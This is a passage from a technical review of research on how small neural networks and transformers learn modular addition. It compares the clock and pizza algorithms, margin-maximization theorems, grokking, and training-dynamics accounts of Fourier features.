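They also gave the two inputs separate embedding tables, so a number could have different positions as a and as b. The two sets of circles often lined up anyway. In one such pizza network, the alignment was slightly off. The logits still depended on a − b, but on one of the circles the correct logit was close to its highest for 6 and 3 instead of for two equal numbers.

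### The explanation by relative strength

Zhong and colleagues explain the boundary between the two algorithms by the relative strength of attention and the linear layers, which form weighted sums. The network learns the clock when a high attention rate makes attention more prominent, and the pizza when a low rate makes the linear layers more prominent.

They explain the effect of width by arguing that a wider network strengthens the linear layers more than it strengthens attention. In a wider network, the linear layers produce longer lists of values, but each attention share is still a single number. The networks in these experiments have four heads at every width. At the position where the network gives its answer, each head divides its attention between two inputs, so one number fixes both shares. Attention therefore has only four adjustable shares for each pair of inputs, whether the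 layer after it has 128 neurons or 2,048.

The experiment supports the claim that architecture has an effect, because Zhong and colleagues chose the attention rate and width at random. A hidden factor therefore cannot have determined both these settings and the algorithm learned. The boundary between the two algorithms also moves towards higher attention rates as networks get wider. Extending this trend correctly predicted that a wide enough network would learn the pizza algorithm even with ordinary attention.

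To test this, they trained transformers with a width of 1,024, twice the largest width in the original runs, and an attention rate of 1. After several tries, they got one with circular embeddings, a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995. By both metrics, this network is a clearer example of the pizza algorithm than Model A.

### Both algorithms in one architecture

The wide pizza network supports the boundary, but it also shows that learned attention does not by itself lead to a clock. It does not show how often such networks learn pizzas, because Zhong and colleagues mention several tries but describe only the successful one. The others may have been clocks, or they may have lacked circular embeddings. If many were clocks, then width and attention rate only change the odds of each algorithm, and the random starting weights determine which one a given network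 learns. In their abstract, Zhong and colleagues attribute the choice of algorithm to small changes in initialization as well as in hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training.

A network's behavior can also change during training while its architecture stays the same. Zhong and colleagues tracked a transformer with ordinary attention (α = 1) and saw pizza-like logit patterns early on, which gradually disappeared. The early network was not necessarily a complete pizza, because the pairs of principal components they examined may not yet have formed proper circles. But a low attention rate cannot explain the early patterns, since α was 1. At most, architecture determines which algorithm remains at the end, and the algorithm found could then depend on how long the network trains.

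Zhong and colleagues also suggest that a single trained network may contain both algorithms, with some of its circles following the clock algorithm and others the pizza algorithm. They describe the transition between the algorithms as sharp, yet they observed a continuous range of scores across it. Neither metric could identify a hybrid, because each gives one number for the whole network. An intermediate score could come from a mixture of pure clocks and pure pizzas or from circles that each behave in an intermediate way. Circle isolation could separate these cases, but the sweep relied on the two metrics.

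Logits can also be misleading when attention is uniform. The network that Yip and colleagues studied in detail averaged its inputs, but its logits were closer to the clock formula.

### Networks without circles

The boundary describes only the networks that formed circular embeddings. Zhong and colleagues selected these with a measure called circularity. For each of the first four principal components, they calculated the largest share of its variation that a single frequency accounts for, then averaged the four shares. A score of 100 percent means all four components are pure waves. The cut-off was 99.5 percent, and Models A and B both scored about 99.8 percent.

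Of the one-layer networks, 34.31 percent passed, compared with 9.95 percent of those with two layers, 11.55 percent with three and 6.08 percent with four. Zhong and colleagues left the rejected networks' algorithms for later study. When they plotted all the one-layer networks, including the rejected ones, the pattern was noisier.

The strict cut-off may also reject networks that have clean circles. If two circles are almost equally strong, the principal components can mix their waves. A component made of two waves in equal parts scores only 0.5, even if both waves are perfect. The share of networks that use circles could therefore be higher than 34 percent.

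The filter excludes about two thirds of the one-layer networks from the comparison. The attention rate seems to affect which ones are excluded, since Zhong and colleagues noticed non-circular networks at low attention rates. For a given width and attention rate, the boundary therefore shows whether a network with circular embeddings is more likely to be a clock or a pizza, but not how likely a network is to have circular embeddings.

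### Why the explanation does not predict the boundary

Zhong and colleagues arrived at their explanation after seeing the results. It accounts for why more attention favors clocks and more width favors pizzas, but it does not predict where the boundary between them lies. They do not define prominence as a quantity that can be calculated from the width and the attention rate, so the explanation would fit a boundary at α = 0.2 as well as one at α = 0.8.

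The direction of the width effect is also less obvious than the explanation makes it seem. Each head uses a quarter of the network's width, so a wider network has larger heads that can calculate their attention shares in more complex ways. This could be a reason to expect width to favor the clock. A direct test would vary the number of heads while keeping the width fixed. If having few attention shares holds the clock back, adding heads should move the boundary towards lower attention rates. The main experiments cannot settle this because they all used the same number of heads.

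Features of the architecture other than attention strength also matter. Zhong and colleagues found large differences in distance irrelevance even among networks without attention, depending on whether the network added the two embeddings or placed them side by side. Training settings may matter too, since the sweep used only one modulus, one learning rate and one weight decay. With different settings, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found that networks with uniform and learned attention had overlapping values on both metrics, though gradient symmetricity separated the networks better than distance irrelevance did.

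A deeper difficulty is that the architecture rarely makes either algorithm impossible. A network with ordinary attention can learn to give both inputs equal shares, which is all the pizza algorithm needs. A network with a low attention rate can still multiply. If v_a and v_b are a head's transformed copies of the two inputs and s is the share it would ordinarily give to a, the head's output is:

(1 − α)(v_a + v_b) + α(s · v_a + (1 − s) · v_b)

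The first part only adds, while the second can multiply because s depends on the inputs. Reducing α weakens the second part but removes it only at α = 0. At α = 0.25, weights four times as large would restore the multiplying part to full strength. They would also enlarge the adding part, which would remain unless another head cancelled it. Even without learned attention, a ReLU layer can approximate the clock's logits by combining squares of sums.

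The attention rate therefore mainly changes how large the weights must be for each algorithm, and perhaps how easily training finds it. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so the boundary could mark the point where the clock's penalty becomes smaller than the pizza's. It could also mark the point where the clock starts to develop faster than the pizza. Zhong and colleagues did not measure the penalty or the speed of either algorithm across the sweep, so their results do not distinguish between these possibilities.

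## The margin account and what it leaves undecided

Zhong and colleagues explain the choice of algorithm by the network's architecture. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) start instead from the training objective and work out which of the networks that answer every pair correctly has the largest margin. The margin is the smallest gap, over all input pairs, between the correct logit and the highest wrong one, with the overall size of the weights held fixed. Morwani and colleagues prove that Fourier features maximize the margin in a simplified network, but they do not work out what their theorem implies for the clock and the pizza.

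### Why weak regularization favors large margins

A network can widen every gap between its logits by enlarging its weights. In Morwani and colleagues' network, doubling all the weights multiplies every logit by eight, because each logit is a sum of products of three weights. Margins are therefore comparable only between networks with the same norm, a single number measuring the overall size of the weights.

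Regularization adds a penalty on the norm of the weights to the loss. If a network has margin γ at norm 1, then at norm R every correct logit leads by at least γR³, and the input pair with the smallest lead adds roughly e^(−γR³) to the loss. When the penalty is weak, R can grow large, and the pairs with the smallest leads then account for nearly all of the remaining loss. A network with a larger γ reaches the same loss at a lower norm. Doubling γ reduces the required norm by about 21 percent.

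For the limiting case, Morwani and colleagues rely on a 2019 theorem by Wei and colleagues. By that theorem, the margin of the network with the lowest penalized loss approaches the largest possible margin as the strength of the penalty approaches zero. This holds for any norm, but gradient descent may not find that network. Results about which networks optimizers reach are weaker. For example, the results in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) concern the KKT conditions, which are local, so a network can satisfy them without having the largest margin overall.

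### The theorem for modular addition

Morwani and colleagues' Theorem 7 describes a network that gives candidate c the following logit:

Σ (u(a) + v(b))² · w(c), summed over the neurons

Here u, v and w are one neuron's weights for the first input, the second input and the output. The theorem has five conditions:

- The network has one hidden layer, whose neurons square their pre-activation and have no added constants.
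- The two inputs have separate weights, so u and v can differ.
- The modulus p is an odd prime, and the data contain all p² pairs.
- There are at least 4(p − 1) neurons.
- The norm is the L2,3 norm, which cubes the length of each neuron's weight vector, adds up the cubes and takes the cube root.

Under these conditions, the largest possible margin at a norm of 1 is:

√(2/27) / (√p · (p − 1))

In every network that reaches this margin, the u, v and w of each active neuron are cosine waves that share one frequency and one amplitude. Their phases satisfy θ_u + θ_v = θ_w, so in the notation used so far, the output phase is φ_L + φ_R. Each of the (p − 1)/2 frequencies appears in at least one neuron.

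The required width is 232 neurons for p = 59 and 448 for p = 113. Both are below the 512 neurons in the transformers that Zhong et al. and Nanda et al. studied at those moduli.

Morwani and colleagues use a less common norm that adds cubes, whereas standard weight decay corresponds to the L2 norm, which adds squares. They chose the cubic norm because a neuron's output also grows with the cube of its weights. Splitting one neuron into several smaller copies then changes neither the network's output nor its norm, so they can combine neurons as the proof requires.

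The theorem was tested on a network with 500 neurons and p = 71. With a small L2,3 penalty, the network's margin approached the predicted maximum and almost every neuron had a single frequency. In a ReLU network trained with an ordinary L2 penalty, the neurons were close to single-frequency, with the main frequency typically accounting for about 90 percent of a neuron's input wave. In both networks, the neurons were spread almost evenly over the frequencies.

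The theorem does rule out some alternatives. Morwani and colleagues describe a network that memorizes the addition table, using two neurons for each pair. Even with its weights balanced as well as possible, this network has a margin of only 0.385/p². That is about a sixth of the maximum at p = 71, and the fraction shrinks as p grows.

### How the proof works

The margin is hard to analyze because it is a minimum over pairs and wrong answers, and a minimum does not split into separate contributions from each neuron. Morwani and colleagues replace both minimums with averages, which can be split this way. They subtract the average wrong logit from the correct logit, then average over all pairs. The result is never smaller than the margin, so its largest possible value is an upper limit on the margin.

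For one neuron, the average is:

2/((p − 1)p²) · Σ û(j) v̂(j) ŵ(−j), summed over the frequencies j ≠ 0

The hats denote Fourier coefficients, which give the strength and phase of each frequency in the weights. The squares u(a)² and v(b)² drop out because each depends on only one input and so cannot favor the correct answer on average. The rest comes from the product 2u(a)v(b).

In this sum, frequency j contributes the product of the three strengths times cos(θ_u + θ_v − θ_w). Changing the phases does not change the norm, so in the best neuron the cosine equals 1, which means θ_u + θ_v = θ_w (mod 2π).

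The single frequency follows because the norm limits the sum of the squared strengths, while a frequency's contribution is a product of three strengths. If a neuron divides its weights equally between two frequencies, each strength falls by a factor of √2 and each contribution by a factor of 2.83. The two contributions together are only 71 percent of what one frequency would give.

A whole network can reach the upper limit only if the minimums equal the averages, so every pair must have the same lead and all the wrong answers must tie. Morwani and colleagues build a network that meets these conditions from eight neurons per frequency, or 4(p − 1) in all. Two neurons produce each of the four products in the expansion of cos(w_k(a + b − c)).

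The same requirement explains why every frequency appears. If all the wrong answers have equal logits, the logits for an input pair form a single spike at the correct answer. A spike contains every frequency, and a single-frequency neuron can supply only one of them, so the network needs neurons at every frequency.

### What the phase constraint leaves free

The constraint fixes the sum of a neuron's two input phases relative to its output phase, but not their difference, φ_L − φ_R, which determines whether the neuron responds more to close or to distant pairs. Because the proof averages over all pairs, a neuron that favors close pairs does exactly as well as one that favors distant pairs.

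Morwani and colleagues start from the fact that cos(w_k(a + b − c)) is largest at the correct answer. They note that this fact also leads to the other algorithms that Zhong and colleagues found, including the pizza algorithm. They do not ask whether the clock or the pizza algorithm has the larger margin.

Their theorem contains enough to answer this for their own network. The calculation that follows is not in their paper but is derived here from the theorem's neurons. Up to scale, each neuron adds the following to the logit of c:

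(cos(w_k a + φ_L) + cos(w_k b + φ_R))² · cos(w_k c + φ_L + φ_R)

If φ_L and φ_R vary independently and evenly over the circle, the average over many neurons is:

½ cos(w_k(a + b − c))

This is the clock's logit at half strength. If instead φ_L = φ_R in every neuron and only their common value varies, the average is:

cos²(w_k(a − b)/2) · cos(w_k(a + b − c))

This is the pizza algorithm's logit with the squared distance factor that He and colleagues found for such neurons. The two arrangements have the same weight norm because shifting a wave's phase does not change the length of its weight vector.

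When all (p − 1)/2 frequencies are added with equal strength, the sum of cos(w_k n) is (p − 1)/2 if n is a multiple of p and −1/2 otherwise. (Morwani and colleagues' appendix gives 0 for the second value, a slip that does not affect their argument.) With independent phases, the correct answer therefore leads by p/4 for every pair. With equal phases, it leads by p/2 if a = b but only p/8 if a and b differ, because of the false peaks at 2a and 2b.

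The case p = 5 is small enough to check by hand:

| Inputs | Phases | Correct logit | Highest wrong logit | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Independent | 1 | −0.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 and 2 | Equal | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.625 |
| 1 and 1 | Independent | 1 | −0.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 and 1 | Equal | 2 | −0.5 | 2.5 |

Only the smallest lead counts towards the margin, so equal phases halve it. After dividing by the cube of the L2,3 norm, the margin with independent phases is exactly the maximum in Theorem 7, and the margin with equal phases is still half of that. Yet the neurons in both networks are individually optimal. Measured against the average wrong answer and averaged over all 25 pairs, the lead is 1.25 in both networks. Equal phases give larger leads to the five pairs with identical inputs, which doesn't raise the margin, and smaller leads to the other twenty.

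The phases can reach the maximum margin without being fully independent. If each neuron's phase difference is plotted as a point on a circle, the average of these points, weighted by the neurons' contributions, must lie at the center for every frequency. Otherwise, some of the false peaks remain and the wrong answers do not tie. Two groups of neurons with phase differences of 0 and 180 degrees can meet this condition. Morwani and colleagues' construction uses differences of 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, with two neurons at each.

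Suppose the average lies at a distance r from the center, in the direction of zero phase difference, and the sums of the phases are still evenly spread. The smallest lead is then p(2 − r)/8. It falls linearly from p/4 for balanced phases (r = 0) to p/8 for equal phases (r = 1), so even a partial imbalance reduces the margin.

Theorem 7 does not determine the phase difference of any individual neuron, but it does determine the behavior of the whole network. The logits of a maximum-margin network of this type do not depend on the distance between a and b. They match those of the clock algorithm, although the network only adds its inputs and squares the result.

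### Networks with only a few frequencies

Trained transformers use only some of the available frequencies. Zhong and colleagues' Model A used three circles, and *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (2026) analyzes a public transformer with p = 113 in terms of five key frequencies. McCracken and colleagues point out that a number of frequencies proportional to log p is enough for a margin that grows with log p.

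With few frequencies, equal phases reduce the margin by far more than half. In a network of squaring neurons with p = 59 and Model A's frequencies (3, 17 and 44) at equal strength, every pair of inputs has a lead of 0.532 when the phases are independent. When the phases are equal, a pair of inputs that differ by 26 has a lead of only 0.018, about 29 times smaller. This pair's distance factor is low on all three circles, and the answer 20 away from the correct one scores almost as high.

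Margins therefore seem to favor the clock's logits even more strongly in a network with three circles. Model A nevertheless learned the pizza, probably because it could not easily produce the clock's logits. It adds embeddings from one shared table, so its neurons have nearly equal phases and cannot use a balanced arrangement of phases. Accompanying pizzas, the weaker circles that raise the logits of distant pairs, partly substitute for that arrangement.

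The result that every frequency appears also depends on the norm. Under the L2,3 norm, three circles with independent phases reach only 35 percent of the maximum margin at p = 59. Under the ordinary L2 norm, with the same number of neurons per circle, the three circles have a margin about 8 percent larger than all 29 together. The L2 norm favors concentrating the output in a few large neurons, because a neuron's output grows with the cube of its weights but its contribution to the squared norm grows only with the square. The comparison shows that using more frequencies does not always give a larger margin, but it also uses squaring neurons, so it does not explain why transformers with ReLU layers learn few frequencies.

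### What changes outside the theorem's conditions

If the two inputs share one table of weights and the network adds them before the neurons, then u = v and every single-frequency neuron has φ_L = φ_R. No combination of such neurons can give all pairs the same lead, so the proof's last step fails. The half-size margin of the equal-phase network may not be the best available. Neurons that mix several frequencies can cancel the false peaks, but this uses some of the norm, and Theorem 7 does not establish whether the net effect is a larger margin.

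The proof depends on expanding a square into u², v² and 2uv, and ReLU has no such expansion. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* proves that ReLU networks with summed inputs from a shared table can reach a certain margin and generalize, and its proof builds one with a construction similar to the pizza algorithm. The theorem requires more than 650,000 neurons for two inputs and p = 59. The paper describes the estimate as conservative and reports that trained ReLU networks reach much larger margins with far fewer neurons. The result therefore does not show that the pizza algorithm is the maximum-margin solution for ReLU.

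Theorem 7 assumes that the network trains on all pairs, but Zhong et al. and Nanda et al. held some back. The training loss then does not directly depend on the leads of the missing pairs, so a network could have a large margin on its training pairs and a small one on distant pairs left out of training.

### More than two inputs

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, extended the theorem to sums of n numbers. Their neurons raise the pre-activation to the power n instead of squaring it, and the norm changes to match. The largest possible margin is:

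2 · n! / ((2n + 2)^((n+1)/2) · (p − 1) · p^((n−1)/2))

For n = 2 this is Morwani and colleagues' result. The theorem requires 2^(2n−2) · (p − 1) neurons, a number that quadruples with each additional input. Li and colleagues trained a network of exactly this width, 2,944 neurons, on sums of four numbers with p = 47. Each neuron had a single frequency, and together the neurons covered all the frequencies almost uniformly.

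The phase constraint also generalizes to n inputs, whose phases must add up to the output phase. This leaves n − 1 phases free in each neuron instead of one. Equal phases then reduce the correct answer's lead more than they do with two inputs, as extending the calculation to three inputs shows. With equal phases and all frequencies, the height of each answer is proportional to the number of ways to reach it by drawing n times from the inputs with repetition. For the inputs 0, 1 and 2 and any prime p from 7 upwards, the answers 0 to 6 have heights of 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1, so the correct answer, 3, leads by 1. With independent phases, it has a height of 6 and the others have a height of 0, so equal phases reduce the lead to a sixth.

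### Margins and grokking

In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) used margins to explain why networks eventually generalize. They studied the same kind of network as Morwani and colleagues, with neurons that square their input and separate weights for the two numbers being added.

Mohamadi and colleagues divide training into two stages. At first the weights change so little that the network behaves like a kernel method, a model that combines fixed features. The network can fit the training pairs in this stage, but the training procedure works the same way however the numbers are relabeled, so it does not favor addition over a scrambled version of the addition table. They proved that the squared error on the full table therefore stays high in this stage unless the network is trained on a constant fraction of all the pairs. Later, regularization pushes the network out of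 this stage and towards a large margin.

For the second stage, they measured the weights by the ℓ∞ norm, the size of the largest single weight, because earlier work had linked it to Adam and AdamW, the optimizers most common in grokking experiments. They proved that if a network's width is proportional to p and it fits its n training pairs with a margin that grows in proportion to p, its error rate on all pairs is at most about √(p^(5/3)/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. A training set somewhat larger than p^(5/3) is therefore enough for a low error rate, and its share of the p² pairs shrinks toward zero as p grows.

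Both phase arrangements satisfy the margin condition. With 16 neurons per frequency and no weight larger than 1, the smallest lead is 4p for balanced phases and 2p for equal phases. The theorem therefore predicts that either network will generalize. It explains why both clock-like and pizza-like solutions succeed, but it doesn't predict which one a network will learn.

The ℓ∞ norm also weakens the case for pure cosine waves. A square wave has a stronger main frequency than a cosine with the same largest weight. By the Fourier sum in Morwani and colleagues' proof, a neuron with square waves has roughly twice the average margin of one with cosines. This fits Swaroop's observation that trained input weights resemble square waves, though it does not establish the cause. Zhong and colleagues trained their transformers with AdamW, so the norm in Theorem 7 may not be the relevant one for them. Their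 architecture also differs from the one in the theorem.

### Attention

Searches of work from 2025 and 2026 found no theorem that identifies the maximum-margin solution for a transformer with attention on modular addition. Existing results for models with attention concern other tasks or comparisons.

*Why Do You Grok?* and *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* study transformers only in experiments. Mohamadi and colleagues found that a one-layer transformer, like their simpler network, stays close to a kernel method until it has fitted the training pairs. Li and colleagues trained one-layer transformers with 160 attention heads on sums of four numbers and found that the attention weights followed two-dimensional cosine patterns. Attention that varies in this way could help multiply the inputs' waves, as the clock requires. But Li and colleagues did not determine whether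 these transformers used the clock or the pizza algorithm, and they acknowledge that there is still no theoretical account of transformers on this task.

The closest theoretical result is in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026), which covers a one-layer transformer with attention on modular addition. Under its assumptions, any network that memorizes the training pairs has a larger norm than the smallest Fourier solution. A network that needs a smaller norm for the same lead has a larger margin, so this is close to a margin result. But it compares memorization with Fourier solutions, and clock and pizza are both Fourier solutions.

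Most margin theory for attention is about selecting tokens. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) cites studies in which training attention amounts to finding the widest separation between tokens to keep and tokens to ignore. Modular addition has no token to ignore, since the answer depends equally on both inputs.

*How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) proves a margin result for a transformer trained to recognize patterns in strings. The attention pattern forms in the first phase of training, then barely changes in the second, while the linear layer moves towards its maximum margin. Nobody has shown that training on modular addition follows the same two phases, but if it did, the margin would shape only the layers after attention, and the first phase would already have settled whether attention multiplies the inputs.

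Theorem 7 is hard to extend to transformers, partly because multiplying all of a transformer's weights by a constant does not multiply its logits by a fixed power of that constant. Enlarging the weights that set the attention shares makes the shares more uneven instead of scaling the output. Even with uniform attention, the skip connection carries embeddings past some of the weight matrices, so different parts of a logit grow at different rates. Wei and colleagues' theorem, which links weak regularization to the maximum margin, does not apply to such a network. To predict Zhong and colleagues' boundary, a theorem would have to compare the weight norms that the clock and the pizza need to reach the same lead at each width and attention rate.

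## Symmetry and training-dynamics accounts

Margin arguments compare networks after training. Two other kinds of theory explain why Fourier features appear, one starting from the symmetries of modular addition and the other from how weights change during training. The training theories also show that much depends on whether the two inputs share their weights, but they do not predict the boundary that Zhong and colleagues found between clock and pizza networks.

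### Shifting and swapping the inputs

If a rises by s and b rises by t, the correct answer c rises by s + t. For example, with p = 59, raising the inputs in 5 + 20 = 25 by 3 and 10 gives 8 + 30 = 38, so the answer rises by 13. The addition table therefore stays the same under all p² of these shifts of a, b and c, one for each choice of s and t. Swapping a and b also leaves the task unchanged.

Fourier features are the natural coordinates for shifts, because a shift only multiplies each of them by a constant. Wang and colleagues used this to derive the features from the training data instead of assuming them. For each value of *a*, they wrote the pairing between *b* and the correct answer as a *p* × *p* matrix, which moves the entries of a list along by *a* places. They looked for lists that all these matrices only multiply by a number. If moving one place multiplies a list by ω, then *p*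 moves multiply it by ω^p. Since *p* moves also return the list to its starting position, ω^p = 1, and the lists that satisfy this are the Fourier waves. For XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit, the same method gives patterns of +1 and −1 instead of waves, and the weights of networks trained on XOR moved towards those patterns.

The clock's logit, cos(w_k(a + b − c)), stays the same under every shift because s and t cancel. The pizza's logit also contains the distance factor, which depends on a − b, and a shift changes that difference by s − t. For k = 1, shifting the inputs from 5 and 20 to 8 and 30 changes the factor from 0.698 to 0.389. Only shifts with s = t preserve the pizza's logits for every pair, and for p = 59 these are 59 of the 3,481 shifts. Swapping a and b changes neither algorithm's logits.

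The clock therefore has all the symmetries of the task, while the pizza has only some of them. A trained network doesn't have to share every symmetry of its task, so this difference alone doesn't favor the clock.

One obstacle is the embedding. Moving every row of an embedding table along by s places shifts the network's response to a by s. If both inputs use the same table, the response to b also shifts by s. A shared table therefore allows a shift of a by s and b by t only when s = t, and the pizza algorithm is already symmetric under these joint shifts.

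Separate weights for a and b remove this obstacle. If such a network starts from random weights and trains on the whole addition table, a trained network and a shifted copy of it are equally likely outcomes. This symmetry applies to the distribution of outcomes over many runs, so a single run can still end in a pizza whose weak pairs lie at one particular distance, as in Zhong and colleagues' networks with separate embedding tables, while another run puts them at a different distance. If that distance varies evenly over the runs, the logits averaged over runs are those of a clock, even though no single network is a clock. Holding back some pairs for testing breaks the symmetry slightly, since a shift moves some test pairs onto training pairs.

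The swap symmetry affects training, but it cannot separate the algorithms. He and colleagues trained a network on 75 percent of the pairs. The network adds two embeddings from a shared table, so swapping the inputs never changes the logits. At the end of the memorization stage, it also answered test pairs correctly if their swapped versions were in the training set, and it failed on all other test pairs.

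### Four theories of training

He and colleagues mathematically tracked this network's weights from their random starting values. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended the analysis from modular addition to all finite groups. A finite group is a finite set of elements with a rule for combining them, such as the ways to rearrange three objects. Wang and colleagues' derivation of the Fourier features belongs to a third theory of training. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) proposed a general account of how two-layer networks learn features one after another, with modular addition as one case.

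All four theories assume a network with small initial weights and one layer of neurons between input and output. Their set-ups differ mainly in the input weights and the loss. Cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct answer. Squared-error loss measures how far the outputs are from fixed target values.

| Theory | Input weights for a and b | Neurons in the main analysis | Loss |
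|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, modular addition | Shared | Squaring | Cross-entropy |
| He and colleagues, group composition | Separate in the main theorem, shared in later proofs | Squaring | Cross-entropy |
| Wang and colleagues | Separate | Smooth, such as GeLU | Cross-entropy with weight decay |
| Kunin and colleagues | Separate | Squaring | Squared error |

### Shared weights: the phase difference is zero from the start

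In the modular-addition paper by He and colleagues, the shared weights give each neuron a single input phase φ for each frequency.

While the weights are small, all logits are near zero and every answer has nearly the same probability. He et al. show that lowering the loss then amounts to increasing the gap between the correct logit and the mean logit, averaged over all input pairs. Morwani et al. use the same average in their margin proof. Because it is a sum of separate terms for each neuron and frequency, the neurons and frequencies all develop independently at this stage.

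For one frequency in one neuron, let A be the strength of the input wave and B the strength of the output wave. Let D = 2φ − ψ be the mismatch between the input phase φ and the output phase ψ. Their equations are:

dA/dt ≈ 2p · A · B · cos D

dB/dt ≈ p · A² · cos D

dD/dt ≈ −p · (4B − A²/B) · sin D

The waves grow fastest when the mismatch D is zero, and the third equation drives D towards zero if the waves start with equal strengths. If D starts above 90 degrees, the waves shrink until it drops below 90 and then grow. The phases align early. If A and B start out equal, sin D has fallen to a fourteenth of its initial value by the time B has doubled.

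Waves also grow faster as they get larger, so a frequency that gets ahead in a neuron outgrows the others. He et al. proved that if all the frequencies start at equal strength, the one with the smallest initial mismatch very probably comes to dominate. They compare the random starting values to lottery tickets.

With many neurons, the input phases remain evenly spread around the circle, and each neuron's output phase settles at 2φ, twice its input phase. These phases produce logits like the pizza's, so the theory describes in detail how a pizza-like network forms. But the distance factor comes from the shared weights, and no choice of starting values could remove it from single-frequency neurons of this kind.

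Replacing the squaring neurons with ReLU neurons adds small amounts of other frequencies. When He and colleagues started each neuron at a single frequency k, the input weights also picked up 3k, 5k and higher odd multiples. They calculated that the push towards the r-th multiple is proportional to 1/r². These odd multiples do not account for the waves at 2k that Yip and colleagues found, which make a pizza network's logits depend less on distance.

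### Separate weights: training fixes the sum of the phases

The order of the elements can matter in a group, so He and colleagues' group-composition paper gives every neuron separate weights for the two inputs. Training first changes only the direction of each weight vector, keeping its length at 1. It then fixes the directions and changes only the scale of the output.

For modular addition, the first stage moves each neuron uphill on this quantity:

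Σ A · B · C · cos(φ_L + φ_R − ψ), summed over the frequencies

Here A and B are the strengths of the two input waves, C is the strength of the output wave, and all the values are for a single frequency. He and colleagues proved that, with probability 1, each neuron ends up with a single frequency and with φ_L + φ_R = ψ. A neuron divided between two frequencies can be at a stationary point, but a slight imbalance between them grows until only one remains. The other unwanted stationary points are either unstable in the same way or reached only from a set of starting values with probability zero.

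In the second stage, the scale grows at least logarithmically with training time and the loss approaches zero. This result assumes that the first stage has already given the correct answer the highest logit.

The quantity that training increases in each neuron depends on the sum of the two input phases but not on their difference, so the theorem does not determine φ_L − φ_R in any neuron. In an experiment with 1,024 neurons and a group equivalent to addition modulo 15, He and colleagues found that the two input phases were evenly spread and independent of each other. They present a later theorem as the proof of this observation, but that theorem gives both inputs the same weights, so it covers only the even spread of a single phase, not the independence of the two phases.

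The paper also gives a formula with false peaks at 2a and 2b alongside the experiment with separate weights, but those peaks arise in the shared-weight case and disappear when the two phases are independent.

A symmetry argument that is not in the paper fills the gap for the first stage. Suppose that, in every neuron, φ_L increases by one angle, φ_R by another and ψ by their sum. This rotation is a continuous version of shifting a by s and b by t. It leaves the quantity above unchanged, so training follows the same course, apart from the rotation. The random starting weights are equally likely before and after the rotation, so the final φ_L and φ_R must be independent and uniformly distributed. In a wide network with separate weights, the different phase differences therefore balance out, although the symmetry does not make any single neuron treat all distances alike.

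Wang and colleagues reached the same alignment rule with a more realistic network. They used smooth activation functions and weight decay, and in their experiments they trained it on 80 percent of the pairs. Their simplified equations keep only the leading part of the gradient, which had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the actual gradient in their tests.

In these equations, the strength of a neuron's waves grows at an increasing rate and becomes infinite at a finite time. The equations stop describing a real network before then, but the frequency whose waves would become infinite first dominates. With weight decay of strength λ, a frequency's waves grow only if, without decay, they would have become infinite before a time proportional to 1/λ. Otherwise they fade.

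Wang and colleagues tested the prediction by running the simplified equations and a real network from the same starting weights, with p = 7 and 50 neurons. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency. The prediction was correct for 93 percent of these, compared with the third expected from guessing among the three frequencies.

Weight decay also affected networks trained at p = 113 with wrong labels on 10 percent of the training pairs. Without weight decay, the network memorized all the training pairs and got no new pairs right. With weight decay λ = 0.0001, it learned both the wrong labels and the general rule. At 0.0005 it learned the rule but not the wrong labels, and at 0.001 it failed to learn.

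Their equations also show directly what happens to the phases. Let δ = φ_L + φ_R − ψ be the mismatch, and let g be a positive constant. Wang and colleagues derived the first of the following equations, and the second follows from the same system:

dδ/dt = −g · (BC/A + AC/B + AB/C) · sin δ

d(φ_L − φ_R)/dt = −g · C · (B/A − A/B) · sin δ

The bracket in the first equation is always positive, so the mismatch δ shrinks to zero. The second equation does not drive the phase difference toward any particular value, because the phase difference does not appear on its right-hand side. The phase difference can drift while δ is nonzero, in a direction that depends on which input wave is stronger, and it keeps whatever value it has when δ reaches zero. If the two input waves are equally strong, it never changes.

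Wang and colleagues show that wide networks have logits without a distance factor, assuming independent phases and ReLU neurons. Their training equations assume neurons that are smooth near zero, so the two results do not yet form a single proof. In their experiments, ReLU networks showed the same growth of single-frequency neurons and the same phase alignment, which suggests that the gap is technical.

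### When neurons begin to affect one another

While each neuron develops independently, phase differences can balance across neurons only if the random initialization happens to balance them. Kunin and colleagues also analyze the next stage, in which the neurons jointly reduce the remaining error.

In their account, when a network starts with very small weights, its loss falls in sudden drops separated by long plateaus. During a plateau, most neurons are dormant, meaning that their weights are too small to affect the output. The weights of each dormant neuron turn towards the direction that best matches the remaining error. When a neuron has grown large enough, it becomes active, and the active neurons then adjust together until the loss stops falling. The cycle then repeats with the error that remains.

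For modular addition, Kunin and colleagues represent the number a by a fixed list x of p values, shifted cyclically by a places. The network must output x shifted by a + b places. A dormant neuron's best direction is a set of three cosine waves at the strongest frequency in x. After one group of neurons has learned that frequency, the next group learns the second strongest, and so on. In an experiment with p = 20 and 18 neurons, x contained three frequencies with strengths of 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned them in that order. The theory's formula predicts that the loss falls from 6.56 to 1.56, then to 0.31, then to zero.

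If x contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, as in most other studies, the numbers are treated as symbols with no numerical structure. All frequencies are then equally strong, so the theory does not rank them, and the random starting weights have to break the tie.

The result for a single neuron's phases matches the other theories with separate weights. The sum of the input phases must equal the output phase, apart from an offset that comes from x, and the difference between the input phases is free. Kunin and colleagues also proved that a group of neurons must have an output that depends only on a + b to reach the lowest loss possible with one frequency, so the group's output has no distance factor at that minimum. Six neurons are enough to reach it.

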